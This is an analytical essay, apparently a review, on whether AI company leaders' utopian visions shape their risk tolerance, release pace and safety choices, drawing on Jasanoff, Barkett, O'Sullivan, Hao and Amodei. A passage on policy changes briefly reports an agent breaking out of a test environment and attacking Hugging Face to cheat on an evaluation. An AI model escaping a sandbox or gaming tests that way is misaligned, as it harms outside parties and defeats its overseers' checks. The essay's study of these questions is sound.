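# How utopian visions inside AI companies shape their safety choices

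## Imagined futures, safety choices and how to tell whether one shapes the other

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their leaders also write about the world they expect those models to bring, with cured diseases, abundant energy and less poverty. Much of this writing is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches humans across nearly all mental tasks, and superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds them. The same leaders decide how dangerous a model must be before they hold it back, and how fast to build the next one. The question is whether they would decide differently if they did not imagine that future.

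In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a blog post, *The Gentle Singularity*, that "the takeoff has started" and that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. The post ends with the wish, "May we scale smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence." In November 2026 Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future* in the company's name as well as their own. In it, they call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

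The limit may follow from the vision, since someone who wants that future has a reason to protect it. Or something else, such as a worrying model or political pressure, may have produced the limit, and Altman may then have adjusted the vision to fit. Comparing the two texts does not show which explanation is right. The November text also proposes shared standards, and a company gives up less by doing that than by stopping a training run.

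### What a sociotechnical imaginary is

"Utopian vision" here means a description of a radically better future that a company or its leaders say AI can bring. Scholars of science and technology use a narrower term, the sociotechnical imaginary, which is useful because it distinguishes a belief that influences what an institution does from one person's essay. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term in *Containing the Atom* (2009), which compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea, and they initially applied it to nations. Their edited book *Dreamscapes of Modernity* (2015) extended it beyond nations and included a chapter on the seed company Syngenta.

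In that book Jasanoff redefined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". In the full definition, the people involved also share an idea of the social life that science and technology can make possible, and this way of life would in turn support more science and technology. *Shaping the future* (Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, 2025) reviews 306 papers that use the concept and describes its extension from nation-states to corporations, social movements and professional bodies as one of the two main advances of the 2015 version.

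Because a sociotechnical imaginary must be "collectively held", companies such as IBM and Apple can have one but an individual cannot, according to the Harvard STS Program's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries*. A leader's vision becomes an imaginary only when other people adopt it and start working to make it real. Posting *The Gentle Singularity* was therefore not enough to make it an imaginary, though it might have become one since if OpenAI's staff and investors now act on it.

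"Institutionally stabilized" means that an organisation uses teams, budgets and rules to keep the vision going when its author is busy with something else. In a small example from OpenAI, its new Strategic Futures team opened a blog in August 2026 called Intelligence Age, which is nearly the title of a 2024 essay by Altman. Dean Ball, a member of the team, wrote in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026) that the overarching question was how to restructure a free society so as to preserve individual rights and agency. Ball also warned that posts on the blog give their authors' views and not OpenAI's, so the company is funding work on the question without endorsing any answer.

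"Publicly performed" covers speeches, product launches and essays on personal websites. A prediction from the head of the company building the technology carries more weight than the same prediction from an anonymous blogger.

"Desirable" is the word in Jasanoff's definition that fits AI least comfortably. Futures Garden's *Sociotechnical Imaginaries from Jasanoff* explains that she included it because she thinks efforts to build new technological futures start from hopes of social progress, even when fears accompany them. In AI, the fears are often more prominent than the hopes. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) sorts imaginaries of AI risk into three groups, one of which consists of people who warn of an apocalypse brought on by AGI. This group fits Jasanoff's definition only if the future they desire is the one in which the apocalypse does not happen. That reading seems fair, and it means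 that a person can hold a utopian vision and talk mostly about danger.

*Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, an early research proposal by Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling, described imaginaries as both descriptive and prescriptive: they are pictures of a future that people can reach and ought to reach. This makes company essays hard to interpret, because they often predict a future and endorse it in the same sentence. A reader who objects to the endorsement can seem to be disputing the prediction.

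### Forecasts, ideologies, hype and vanguard visions

A forecast is a claim about what will happen and when. On OpenAI's tenth anniversary, Altman predicted that the company would likely build superintelligence within another ten years, The Decoder reported. Someone who dreaded that outcome could make the same forecast, so a forecast alone is not an imaginary.

An ideology is a general set of beliefs about how society should work, which people could still hold if any particular technology failed. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) gives the example of the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published in 2023 by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, and places it within cyberlibertarianism, the belief that digital technology inherently leads to freedom and that democratic governments hinder this. Ideologies can shape imaginaries. In *TESCREAL*, Émile Torres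 restates an argument made with Timnit Gebru in 2024, that the race to build AGI grew out of a cluster of movements running from transhumanism to longtermism. If Gebru and Torres are right, the companies' visions share an origin, which would make it harder to find two companies whose visions really differ.

Hype is promising more than the evidence supports, in order to win people over. Belsunces Gonçalves uses "deep hype" for promises so large and distant that nobody can check them now. Altman's September 2025 post "Abundant Intelligence" may be an example. It said that with 10 gigawatts of computing power AI could maybe find a cure for cancer, set out a plan for a factory producing a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week, and promised news about how OpenAI would finance it. Whether the post is hype depends on how well the evidence supported the cancer claim, and the "maybe" makes this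 hard to judge. People can hype what they wholly believe, so Altman's sincerity wouldn't settle the question.

A vanguard vision is a future promoted by a small group close to a technology before others widely accept it. The term comes from the sociologist Stephen Hilgartner, and *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) applies it to essays by Altman and by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. One example is Amodei's picture of powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", from *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Most of what company leaders publish about the future is a vanguard vision. Reading an essay more closely will not show whether its vision has become an imaginary inside the company, so that has to be investigated separately.

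### Promises that help to make themselves true

The sociology of expectations studies how claims about future technology affect what people do now. Its main finding, according to Barkett, is that promises attract investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promises more likely to come true. In "Three Observations", posted in February 2025, for example, Altman wrote that the value of more intelligent systems grows so steeply that he saw no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop. Investors who believe this pay for more computers, the computers yield better models, and the better models make the original claim look right. Altman later called a similar loop a "flywheel". This matters for deployment because a vision can speed up AI just by enlarging the budget, even if no one inside the company weighs risks differently. It can do so whether or not the speaker believes the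 promise. Evidence that a vision raised money therefore doesn't show that it shaped a safety choice.

### What the leaders promise

The table lists the benefits that leaders promise in their own texts and what they write there about risk. It includes *The Future is for Everyone*, an August 2026 essay by Mark Zuckerberg of Meta.

| Leader | Date | Promised goods | On risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei (Anthropic) | October 2024 | Physical and mental health, economic development, peace and better government, meaningful work | Risks are all that stands between humanity and a good future, and they are "not predetermined" |
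| Altman (OpenAI) | June 2025 | Abundant intelligence and energy, much faster science, perhaps the start of space colonisation | Solve alignment (getting AI to pursue what people really want), then spread access widely; whole classes of jobs will go |
| Altman and Brockman for OpenAI | November 2026 | Scientific discovery, treatments for disease, new businesses, national security | Keep building, but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people |
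| Zuckerberg (Meta) | August 2026 | New discoveries and drugs, new businesses, prosperity that everyone shares | Balance of power is "the foundation of safety"; other developers talk too much of doom |

Press reports include shorter statements by two others. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested that AI will help cure cancer and eliminate all diseases, according to Tech Policy Press' critical piece *The Myth of AGI*. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and has warned about AI for years, wrote in July 2026 that "We are in the Singularity". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) connects his remark with recent AI advances.

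The leaders promise many of the same benefits. Amodei, Zuckerberg and, in November 2026, Altman and Brockman all include better health, so the wish for it cannot explain why one company is more cautious than another. The leaders differ in what they think could spoil the good future: the risks of the technology itself for Amodei, a concentration of power for Zuckerberg, and the loss of human control for Altman in late 2026. If visions do affect safety choices, they probably do so more through these perceived threats than through the promised benefits.

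How much a leader writes about utopia is also a poor measure of how much it matters to them. Amodei explained that Anthropic had said little about AI's benefits partly because it did not want to sound like a propagandist.

### The three safety choices

Risk tolerance is the probability and size of harm that a decision-maker accepts for a given benefit. When OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI-generated videos, in September 2025, Altman admitted to "some trepidation" and named addiction and bullying as dangers. OpenAI released it anyway because Altman thought it could lead to an explosion of creativity. He said that if most users, looking back over six months, did not feel that Sora had made their lives better, OpenAI would change it significantly or, if that failed, withdraw it. Companies write down their tolerance for much larger harms in a safety framework, a set of published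 rules on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards.

Sora's later history shows the risk of inferring motives from outcomes. OpenAI gave the product up, but the reason Altman gave in August 2026 was that the company wanted its scarce computing power and staff for other things, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网, *Sam Altman最新访谈*, 2026). Anyone who knew only about the condition and the withdrawal would have concluded that the condition led to the withdrawal.

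Deployment pace is how quickly a company trains stronger models and puts them into use. In the same interview, Altman argued that AI becomes safer through real use, incident reports and repeated correction, more than through testing in a closed laboratory. On this view, releasing early is itself a safety measure, at least as long as people can recover from the mistakes. The opposite policy, called pacing, is to deliberately slow, but not halt, the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

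The last choice is how much attention to pay to contingency, the dependence of an outcome on choices that could go otherwise. In June 2025 Altman described technological progress as "one smooth curve" and expected people to adapt, as they had after the industrial revolution. The OpenAI text of November 2026 puts more emphasis on choice: "we must make deliberate choices about the kind of world we want to build." One person can hold both attitudes. Amodei wrote that many of AI's benefits seemed inevitable unless the risks derailed everything, and that people's actions could greatly change those risks. This is the hardest of the three choices to observe, because a company can write about deliberate choices without making any. Attention to contingency is visible when a company spends money or gives up time to secure a result that it could have assumed would come by itself.

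### What would count as evidence

The scholars who developed the concept of imaginaries do not supply a test of cause and effect. Their kind of comparative work interprets meanings, and according to the Harvard STS Program's *Methodological Pointers*, it does not necessarily try to establish causal connections that hold across cases. The same programme's *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project* describes imaginaries as serving both as the ends of policy and as instruments of legitimation. A company may restrain itself or take a gamble for the sake of the future it describes, or it may describe that future to justify what it had already decided. Three standards help to tell these two cases apart.

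One standard is whether people gave the vision as a reason in private as well as in public. Minutes in which a manager argues for accepting a danger because a cure is close would be strong evidence that the vision mattered, while minutes that mention only a rival's launch date would be evidence against it. Such material is rare and varies in quality. Altman once shared a private draft of the post "Planning for AGI and beyond" with a critic, who later published *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* with the changes marked. It seemed to the critic that Altman had cut and reworded passages to allow for more points of view, without moving on the main disagreements. If so, the public text was more accommodating than the thinking behind it. Talks to staff are weaker evidence than drafts, because an executive who expects a leak is also speaking to the public. In October 2026 Altman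 described to employees three proposals for developing AI safely, including one in which a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. The Information reported the talk in *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* by the following week. Even a sincere private reason can be a rationalisation, so this standard is more useful for exposing a pretext than for proving that the vision caused a choice.

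Another standard is whether actors with similar incentives but different visions chose differently. Jasanoff and Kim's comparison of two countries' nuclear programmes is a model for this. The frontier AI companies have similar incentives, since they compete for the same customers, researchers and investors, but their visions may be too alike for such a comparison. Barkett finds the same rhetorical structure in Altman's and Amodei's 2024 essays. Zuckerberg and Amodei disagree much more about what threatens the good future, but Meta makes most of its money from advertising and Anthropic does not, so a difference in the companies' conduct could come from their business models as easily as from their leaders' beliefs.

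The remaining standard is whether the safety choice changed after the vision did. TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* notes that a statement of principles OpenAI issued in 2026 mentions AGI only in passing and dwells on broad deployment. Researchers can look for changed decisions from the date of such a shift. Altman's turn towards limits seems to meet the standard more clearly, but it shows how easily the standard can mislead, because a security incident came before both changes. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in order to cheat on an evaluation. In an interview published days later and reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez, Altman still called superintelligence "incredible, hugely positive". By late August he was naming loss of control and over-concentrated power as the two main worries,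 and by the end of November OpenAI was asking for limits.

In December Altman told a podcast that this was a regretful conclusion for a natural accelerationist (凤凰网, *山姆奥特曼最新访谈*, 2026). Altman also complained that the industry had been offering people abundance in exchange for their freedom and agency, as if they would be content to live as happy pets. So the vision had also changed, from abundance towards people keeping control. But the vision and the policy changed within the same few months, and Altman said in the same interview that contact with OpenAI's newest internal models had shown most human intuitions about the limits of AI to be wrong. The models' capabilities may have changed both. Showing that the vision shaped the policy would require a case where the vision changed first and nothing else important had happened.

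### Four views

Writers give four main answers to how utopian visions affect safety choices. Critics such as Barkett hold that the vision excuses risk and leads to foreclosure, the narrowing of debate when one imagined future makes the alternatives hard to conceive. Amodei takes the opposite view in his writing, that a good future is a reason for care because the better it could be, the more there is to lose. Others argue that delay means more deaths, so large promised benefits justify larger risks. How large depends on whether one counts only people who exist now (a person-affecting view) or also the value of future lives that may never begin (an impersonal view). The fourth answer is that safety choices depend on money and rivalry, and that the essays about utopia serve to support valuations and reassure regulators. Barkett calls this reading incomplete but not wrong.

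## The view that the vision excuses risk and hides alternatives

Critics of the AI companies argue that when a leader promises a vast enough good, the harms AI does today look small. If the leader also presents powerful AI as the next step in human history, there seems little point in asking whether anyone should build it. Someone still has to make sure it arrives safely, and the company already building it looks like the obvious choice. Slower development, public control and leaving some systems unbuilt then drop out of the discussion, they say, although nobody has argued against them. If the critics are right, a vision can lead a company to accept more risk and move faster without anyone there deciding to be reckless.

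### Present harms and distant goods

James O'Sullivan makes the whole argument in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* and spends much of the essay on harms he thinks the promises obscure. Software in Amazon's warehouses dictates workers' movements and monitors their bathroom breaks. Content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, view child abuse and violence to train AI filters, and many are traumatised. Training large models takes enormous amounts of energy, and O'Sullivan writes that companies respond to this complaint by suggesting that AGI might solve climate change.

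The energy example fits the argument best, because there the companies promise a future benefit in return for harm now. The warehouse example fits worst, since Amazon would have reason to monitor its workers even without a vision of superintelligence. In each case O'Sullivan infers that the vision shields the harm from scrutiny. He doesn't describe a meeting where someone weighed the harm and accepted it because of the promised future.

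O'Sullivan's most direct claim about safety choices is that the companies' safety teams provide moral cover for rapid development, because ordinary regulation looks trivial next to research on preventing human extinction. On this account, fear of AI helps justify rapid development, much as hope for it does.

Belsunces Gonçalves explains why it is hard to hold anyone to such promises. The "deep hype" around AGI rests on nine kinds of uncertainty. Four concern the technology itself: what AGI is, what it would be used for, when it will come and how it would make money. The other five concern its consequences for government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. A leader can revise a promise on any of these nine without admitting that it failed. For instance, the predicted date is always near enough to justify investment now but too far off for anyone to have to answer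 for missing it.

The paper is theoretical and uses statements by AI leaders that Belsunces Gonçalves selected, so it shows that these leaders talk this way but not how often. It also treats AGI as technically infeasible, which AI progress since 2025 has made hard to defend. Some of the promises are also specific enough for anyone to check, which the theory doesn't allow for. For example, Amodei defined powerful AI by a list of abilities, including proving unsolved mathematical theorems, and wrote that it could come as early as 2026.

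### Barkett's comparison of two essays

The most detailed evidence about how leaders present history and their own role comes from Barkett's February 2026 comparison of Altman's *The Intelligence Age* with Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Both men published their essays on their personal websites in autumn 2024, for general readers. Altman's essay is about 1,000 words and confident throughout, while Amodei's is about 10,000 words and heavily qualified.

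Barkett used critical discourse analysis, a form of close reading that asks what a text includes and omits, and how its wording relates to the writer's position. Barkett read each essay separately, then looked for features the essays share despite differing in length and tone. Barkett's reasoning is that competitors have an incentive to sound different, so if they still argue in the same way, part of the explanation is probably their shared position as heads of frontier AI companies. Barkett found four shared "operations".

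In self-exemption, a writer rejects the role of prophet and then takes it up. Amodei complains about AI leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", then predicts the defeat of most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan. Barkett's example from Altman is a sentence that begins "It will not be an entirely positive story" and goes on to say that the upside is so tremendous that we owe it to ourselves to work out how to handle the risks. This example is weak, because admitting that there will be bad news is different from denying that one is a prophet.

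Teleological naturalization means describing the results of particular decisions as the natural course of history. Altman lists the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age, then writes that "the path to the Intelligence Age is paved with compute, energy, and human will". Barkett points out that a path exists before anyone chooses to walk it. Altman's account leaves out the companies that chose to build these systems and the investors who paid for them. Barkett also quotes a similar line from Amodei, "this is where humanity was already headed".

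That passage, though, is about democracy and the rule of law, which Amodei thinks AI could help people reach sooner. Elsewhere in the essay he says the triumph of liberal democracy is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". Barkett argues that Amodei cancels this doubt with the phrase "eternal 1991", Amodei's name for a world where democracies keep the upper hand. But Amodei offers that as an optimistic possibility and immediately adds that it will be very difficult to achieve. A better example of naturalization is his remark, near the start of the essay, that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable".

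Qualified acknowledgment means conceding a problem and then reassuring the reader, so that the concession changes nothing. Altman expects AI to affect jobs but writes, "I have no fear that we'll run out of things to do". Amodei lists five factors that limit what intelligence can achieve, such as the time experiments take. He then predicts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, and says he is open to the "perhaps absurd-sounding" idea of 1,000 years. Barkett thinks the limits mainly serve to make these numbers look calculated.

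Barkett distinguishes ordinary caution by whether a concession narrows the claims that follow. By that test, some of Amodei's concessions are real. He uses the limits he concedes to reject the idea that AI would transform the world within days, and he is openly less confident about economic growth and democracy than about medicine. These concessions make the promised good smaller or less certain, but they don't define how much danger would be too much. Amodei largely sets danger aside because his subject is what happens "if everything goes right".

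The last operation is implicit indispensability, in which the company becomes essential to the future without appearing in it as a business. This works mostly by omission, so there is less to quote, but Barkett points to a "we" that can mean either humanity or the company. Altman credits the whole species when he writes that "we have figured out how to melt sand" and turn it into chips. Amodei ends with "We have the opportunity to play some small role in making it real."

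Barkett overstates how little the two essays say about business. He claims that neither mentions the commercial dynamics of AI, but Amodei writes that "powerful market forces" drive its development. Amodei also worries about "talking your book", an investor's phrase for promoting something one has a stake in. Barkett's description fits Altman's essay better. In the full text reposted by the Chinese startup news site Cyzone (创业邦), Altman warns that without enough infrastructure, AI will be so scarce that wars are fought over it and mostly the rich can use it, so he calls for building more infrastructure, which OpenAI needs.

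### Which alternatives disappear

Barkett concludes that the four operations together foreclose alternatives. Futures in which AI develops at another pace or under other institutions "are not argued against" but left out. The views of the poor and the sick are also missing. Both leaders name them as beneficiaries, but they have no say in what gets built or which risks are acceptable.

Amodei's essay contains evidence for and against Barkett's view. He does discuss one alternative to AGI, a set of narrow tools for particular scientific tasks, and argues that AI which only analyses data would do much less for biology than AI which designs and runs experiments. His treatment of people who decline AI's benefits supports Barkett much better. He calls their refusal an "opt-out problem", compares them with the anti-vaccine movement and fears that they could become a "dystopian underclass". He would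 not coerce them, but he doesn't seem to consider that they might have good reasons.

The critics propose alternatives. O'Sullivan points to Indigenous organisations in Canada and New Zealand that require data projects to be accountable to the communities concerned, and to trusts through which workers control their own data. He would give citizens' assemblies real authority over uses such as facial recognition. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can write safety protocols. In *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao favours systems like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, because it needs far less computing infrastructure and no scraped internet content.

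These projects exist, so the companies' visions have not made them unimaginable. O'Sullivan's more plausible claim is that AGI takes money and researchers, leaving too little for other approaches, but he gives no figures to support it. AlphaFold also complicates this claim, because one of the companies pursuing AGI built it.

### Whether this way of talking is peculiar to the companies

Barkett attributes the shared rhetoric partly to the companies' position, but doesn't compare it with the writing of an optimist who doesn't run an AI company. Anyone writing hopefully about a technology might mention its risks briefly and present it as part of a long history of progress. Amodei also published a few weeks after Altman and could have been influenced by him. Barkett accepts that imitation and market pressure may explain part of the similarity.

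*The Stories We Govern By* (2025), by Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev, examines one text from each of three camps outside the frontier companies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that superintelligence would probably wipe out humanity. Andreessen calls in his manifesto for technology to advance without restraint. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded, works on the harms AI does to marginalised people. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared how the writers describe the good future, the social order, the role of science and how much people can still change.

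Oldenburg and Papyshev found determinism in all three texts, including DAIR's. MIRI expects catastrophe and DAIR expects AI to entrench existing inequality unless their recommendations are followed, while Andreessen expects prosperity if governments stay out of the way. This is a problem for Barkett's argument, because if the companies' fiercest critics also write as though the future were nearly settled, we can learn little about the companies in particular from their talk of inevitability. But Oldenburg and Papyshev may be defining determinism too broadly, since someone who writes that a bad thing will happen unless we act is asking the reader to make a choice. DAIR also defends the right to refuse harmful technology, an option Amodei treats as a problem.

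The comparison uses only one text per camp, so it can't show what each camp generally believes. Oldenburg and Papyshev also see deterministic assumptions in government policy, such as the 2023 US executive order that used computing power as a measure of risk. But they say it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers.

In 2024, Gebru and Torres traced the movements behind AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. They argue that its discriminatory attitudes persist among people who build AGI, and that these people use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. Their criticism has become influential, and it offers an account of where the companies' idea of a good future came from, which Barkett's close reading lacks.

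The evidence for this view is a history of ideas, and where an idea came from doesn't settle what it leads people to do now. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan asks whether the label that Gebru and Torres gave these movements is informative. There is reason to doubt that it is on safety, because they apply it to people who disagree about whether AI research should continue. Andreessen wants to speed it up, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the organisation that became MIRI, wants to halt it indefinitely. An ideology that includes both men can't be used to predict whether a company will release a dangerous model.

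### Belief inside OpenAI

Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) comes closer than essays and manifestos to showing whether the people who work at a company believe in its vision, because she interviewed around 260 people, according to Wikipedia's *Empire of AI* article. She said in TechCrunch's *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI* that some of them had voices "shaking from the fervor of their beliefs in AGI". Hao told Big Think that Altman seeks an unusual degree of alignment among OpenAI's staff through a "quasi-religious sense of purpose". She compares this to the civilising mission of the old empires, which let people take part in harmful projects while believing they were doing good.

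If Hao is right, OpenAI's staff share the vision that Altman describes on his website and the company's leaders cultivate it, so it meets more of Jasanoff's definition of an imaginary than Barkett could establish. Hao's reporting also suggests how the vision could excuse risk. An employee who thinks the company is saving humanity may be slower to object to a rushed launch.

But belief can also make people more cautious. Hao's book describes how Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist, burned a wooden effigy at a staff retreat. The effigy represented an AGI that had seemed well behaved and turned out to be deceitful. Sutskever said it was OpenAI's duty to destroy it. The scene was quasi-religious, yet its lesson was that the company should be ready to give up what it had built. Hao's evidence is good on how strongly people at OpenAI believed, but much less decisive on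 whether belief made them careless.

### Concern, cover and the critics' replies

None of this work traces the visions' influence to an actual decision. Barkett acknowledges that the analysis covers only the texts of the essays and leaves open whether readers accept, resist or reinterpret them. At least one reader resisted within days, when Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) complained that Altman had not bothered to counter people's fears. Barkett's sample is also small, with only two essays, both written before Altman and Amodei called for slowing down in 2026.

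Another problem with Barkett's argument is how it treats executives' qualified acknowledgments of risk. Altman gives risk a sentence or two, which Barkett calls a token. Amodei explains at length why he usually talks about risk, which Barkett calls a performance of reasonableness that makes the vision more credible. A sincere and worried executive could have written either passage, and it is hard to see what such a person could write in an optimistic essay that Barkett would accept.

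Barkett replies that the argument doesn't depend on sincerity. The finding about Amodei "is not evidence of bad faith", and a concession can reassure readers whether or not the writer means it. That is fair, but if sincere and insincere concessions look the same on the page, the finding can't show whether concern about risk affects what the company does. It would help more to look for concessions that commit the company to something, such as the condition Altman gave for withdrawing Sora, but neither 2024 essay contains one.

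The critics can also answer the objection about staff by saying that foreclosure may work mainly on outsiders. If legislators and journalists assume that AGI is coming and that only these companies understand it, the companies will face less pressure to justify their pace, whatever their own employees think. Barkett therefore wants public forums that present the branching points in AI development as choices, and settings where the companies have to argue openly for their interests as businesses. Barkett gives a similar answer to those who see the essays as advertising, because disclosure rules might be enough to correct an advertisement but not to remove the authority that a company gains by defining the future.

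The calls to slow down are harder for the critics to explain. Barkett wrote that these visions leave out futures with a different pace, and within months the same leaders were describing one. The critics' best reply is that even in the slower future that Altman and Brockman proposed in November 2026, OpenAI keeps building. On this narrower reading, the vision hides any future in which the company matters less. Researchers could test this by finding out whether a company has seriously considered giving an outside body the power to block its releases, or not building a profitable system.

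## The view that a good future is a reason for care

Dario Amodei promises about as much as any leader the critics complain about, but he treats those promises as a reason to worry. If AI could end most disease, a mistake that prevented this would be far worse than an ordinary industrial accident. On this view, a company that takes its vision seriously should accept less risk. It is less clear whether it should also build more slowly, and Amodei's critics think he has drawn the wrong conclusion.

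### The argument from leverage

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei says that people can greatly change the risks standing in the way of a good future, while market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway. He therefore thinks someone with limited time and money does more good by working on the risks, an approach he calls maximising leverage.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that humanity has a 20% chance of losing the good future, and a year of safety research would cut that to 19%. The research is then worth 1% of that future's value, so the better the future, the more the research is worth. By contrast, a year spent on a cancer drug that another company was about to discover anyway is worth little, however good the drug is. In this argument, the promise of a vast good makes the harm of losing it look enormous, whereas O'Sullivan thinks such a promise makes harm look small.

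The argument that a good future is a reason for care applies only to harms that could prevent that future. It gives no special weight to the monitoring of warehouse workers, for example, so O'Sullivan would still have a complaint even if Amodei is right about leverage.

The argument is also about where to put effort and leaves open how fast to go. A company could follow it by doing only safety research, or by building as fast as it can with a large safety team. The argument applies only to benefits that will arrive without help. Amodei claims this of "many (not all)" benefits, and he is less sure about democracy than about medicine, so by his own reasoning some effort should go into the benefits that markets won't supply.

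### Why describe the good future at all

Leverage is also one reason Amodei said so little about AI's benefits before 2024. He also worries about propaganda and dislikes hearing company leaders talk like prophets. He thinks it is dangerous to see companies as "unilaterally shaping the world" and to view practical technological goals "in essentially religious terms". He avoids talk of uploaded minds and space exploration because he thinks the science-fiction tone puts most people off and brings in unstated assumptions about which future is desirable, though he doesn't say these things are impossible.

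Amodei published the essay anyway because he thinks fear alone doesn't motivate people enough, and that they also need hope and an outcome good enough to make them put their quarrels aside. He returned to this point fifteen months later in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), writing that people who want to speed AI up and people who campaign for safety had both, oddly, failed to offer anything inspiring to fight for.

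The 2026 essay is about the dangers. Amodei asks readers to imagine that a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appears in about 2027. These people might be hostile, or a terrorist or dictator might use them. Even if they traded peacefully, they might leave much of the world out of work. He wants companies to act voluntarily and governments to pass limited rules. He rejects "doomerism", by which he means both quasi-religious thinking about AI risk and the belief that doom is inevitable. He considers that belief false and self-fulfilling.

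### From care to building

Amodei defends running a company that builds the technology he is so worried about by arguing that making AI safe requires building and studying powerful systems, and that a careful company that also competes well can start a "race to the top" on safety. TIME's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy* gives the example of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which Anthropic pledged not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safeguards. Amodei hoped this would press competitors to make similar promises and eventually inspire binding regulation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies.

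They may have had other reasons. *Don't rely on a race to the top* notes that Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic, which is slow for a race. Meta and other AI companies had in the meantime promised governments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, that they would publish such frameworks, so Anthropic's example may not have been Meta's reason. The same piece argues that a race to the top also needs a legal minimum, because competition can't be relied on to make every company safe enough.

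Amodei largely agrees. In the 2026 essay he wrote that the commercial race makes it harder to focus on the danger of AI acting on its own, and that he believed legislation was the only solution. He also feared that companies would save money by removing the filters that stop their models from helping to make biological weapons. Anthropic's good example would do nothing to prevent such a race to the bottom.

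There is some evidence that Anthropic's caution has put it at a disadvantage. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, the interviewer told Amodei that a cynic would call the company's mission marketing, and asked for specific examples. The Singju Post's transcript, *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, includes his example of the first version of Claude. He said Anthropic held it back for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT came out, because it wasn't sure how safe the model was or whether it wanted to start a race.

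Anthropic probably lost a good deal by giving up the chance to be first, so the delay is better evidence of care than anything in an essay. But this account of the delay is Amodei's own, and the delay came about two years before he published his vision. He may well have held that vision privately by then, since he describes it as music that "had been echoing in my head for years".

OpenAI made a more drastic promise in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

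Amodei's careful company stays in the race to influence it, whereas the charter would have OpenAI drop out. The charter is the clearer example of a vision restraining a company, because someone who only wants the good future to arrive shouldn't mind who builds it. However, OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious enough, and few companies think that of a competitor. The charter also says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have enough influence on AGI's effect on society, which is close to Anthropic's reason for building AI.

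In January 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away. This is close to the situation the charter describes, although "could" is weaker than the charter's better-than-even chance. The two companies kept competing after he wrote this.

### Whether imagining a good future makes people protect it

Psychologists can test Amodei's claim about hope, at least on volunteers. One experiment in *Functions of Utopia* (Fernando, Burden and colleagues, 2018) had 201 American participants. Three groups wrote about their own ideal society, and a control group did not. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they wanted to do things like volunteer or give money for social change. The utopia groups averaged 4.76 and the control group 4.34, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The utopia groups were also less satisfied with their society and less inclined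 to think it fair.

A further experiment, with 197 people, varied the order. Those who described the ideal society before the real one became more willing to act. Those who described the real society first were no different from people who hadn't thought about utopia. The result therefore supports Amodei, provided the vision comes before the problems. But the experiment measured what people said they wanted to do a few minutes later, and they had imagined futures of their own choosing, whereas employees of an AI company mostly hear about someone else's.

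In *Greens or space invaders*, Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues gave people a future to imagine. It was either an ecological city with clean energy and just enough for everyone, or a high-tech city with no material limits, where computers and robots met almost every need, much as AI leaders promise. In the first experiment, with 124 people, participants found the two cities about equally appealing. The more they liked the green city, the more they wanted to change society and the more likely they were to give part of a $1 bonus to an environmental charity. Liking the high-tech city had no detectable relationship with wanting social change or donating.

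A second experiment, with 288 people, suggested why, though it mostly measured environmental behaviour, which gave the green city an advantage. Participants thought ordinary people could do less to bring about the high-tech city than the green one. Fernando and colleagues suggest that a high-tech future seems to be coming anyway and that it depends on experts. This is awkward for Amodei, because half of his leverage argument is that much of the abundance will arrive without people's help. His best hope is that they will respond to the other half, that the risks depend on what people do. Employees of an AI company are also the experts, so they may feel far less helpless than the volunteers did, but the obvious way for them to help bring about the future is to build AI.

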